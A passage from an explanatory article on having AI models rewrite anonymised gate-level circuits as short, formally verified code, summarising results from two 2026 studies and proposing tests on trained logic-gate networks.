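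Gates have no rounding errors, but a partial explanation of a logic-gate network could have the same problem. If a reader understood 90% of the final gates, a proof would have to assume that the other 10% always counted toward the wrong class.

### AI-written descriptions of circuits

The strongest use of machine checking would be to have an AI model read the circuit and write a short description, then have a separate program prove that the description always matches the circuit. A person would have to understand only the description. Engineers have begun testing this on chips, where the description is code that might replace a chain of XOR and AND gates with "add 1 to the counter".

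Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, gave AI models lists of two-input gates and bit-storing components with all the names removed. To succeed, a model's code had to be proven equivalent to the circuit and remove more than 60% of the AND, OR, XOR and NOT operations. The second requirement was needed because a model could pass the equivalence check by copying out the gates.

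When the models were given a whole circuit at once, they succeeded in 6 of 21 combinations of model and circuit. The researchers then divided each circuit into pieces, gave each piece to a separate copy of the model, and returned a counterexample whenever a rewrite was wrong. This raised the number of successes to 17. The largest circuit on which the final version of the method succeeded had 4,909 gates. An earlier version succeeded in one of two attempts on a simplified Intel processor with 20,794 gates.

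The pieces had to follow the circuit's structure. Each contained all the logic that determined the next value of a group of related stored bits. When Efe and colleagues cut two of the circuits in other ways, no attempt succeeded, even when the pieces were about the same size.

Gate count was again a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all ten attempts on a 486-gate memory queue but in none of ten on a 111-gate controller, which GPT-6.1-sol managed every time. When the researchers changed how a circuit encoded its stored bits without changing its behaviour, Haiku's successes on the whole circuit fell from ten out of ten to one.

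Models can also appear to read a circuit when they have only recognized it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote one public design in four of five attempts without the circuit being divided into pieces. When the researchers altered the design in four places, the model returned little more than a copy of the gates all five times.

In a test of whether shorter code was easier to understand, Haiku answered 19 questions about 42 equivalent versions of one circuit. It got 44% right for the versions closest to the original gates and 82% to 87% right for versions with at least 40% of the operations removed. Haiku is an AI model, so people might do better or worse.

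Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, worked with circuits that, like ordinary logic-gate networks, store nothing. They combined an AI model with programs that test for known kinds of arithmetic. This system found short code for all 30 circuits in one collection, and they proved every result correct. The largest circuit had 91,584 gates, and its code uses 13 multiplications and 12 additions.

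On one smaller circuit, the method helped the model correct a mistake. The model's code failed the check, so the model tested the circuit with two inputs whose sum was close to a power of two. A sum of 511 added 511 to the result, but a sum of 512 subtracted 512. The model worked out that the circuit treated the sum as a 10-bit number that could be negative, and it fixed the code.

Standard equivalence checkers could directly prove only 15 of the 30 results. The researchers proved the other 15 by using the arithmetic they had recovered to break each proof into manageable parts.

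A correct description isn't always readable, though. Tang and colleagues also started from 100 complete truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits. All the resulting code was correct, but for 20 of the tables it consisted only of operations on single bits. An AI model working without the special programs sometimes produced formulas that failed on a few inputs, and listed those inputs as exceptions.

Neither group tested a trained logic-gate network. People had designed nearly all the circuits, so there was usually a short description to find. The 336-gate circuit for the Game of Life would be a natural next test, since a program could check any proposed rule against all 512 cases. A new circuit trained on an unfamiliar rule would be a better test, because the AI model couldn't recognize the rule.

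A network that recognizes digits would be harder to check. If an AI model wrote a one-page description of one with 48,000 gates, a solver would probably find a picture on which the description and the network disagreed, because most networks of that size have no exact description that short. It would then be more useful to measure how often they disagreed on real digits, especially those the network gets wrong.
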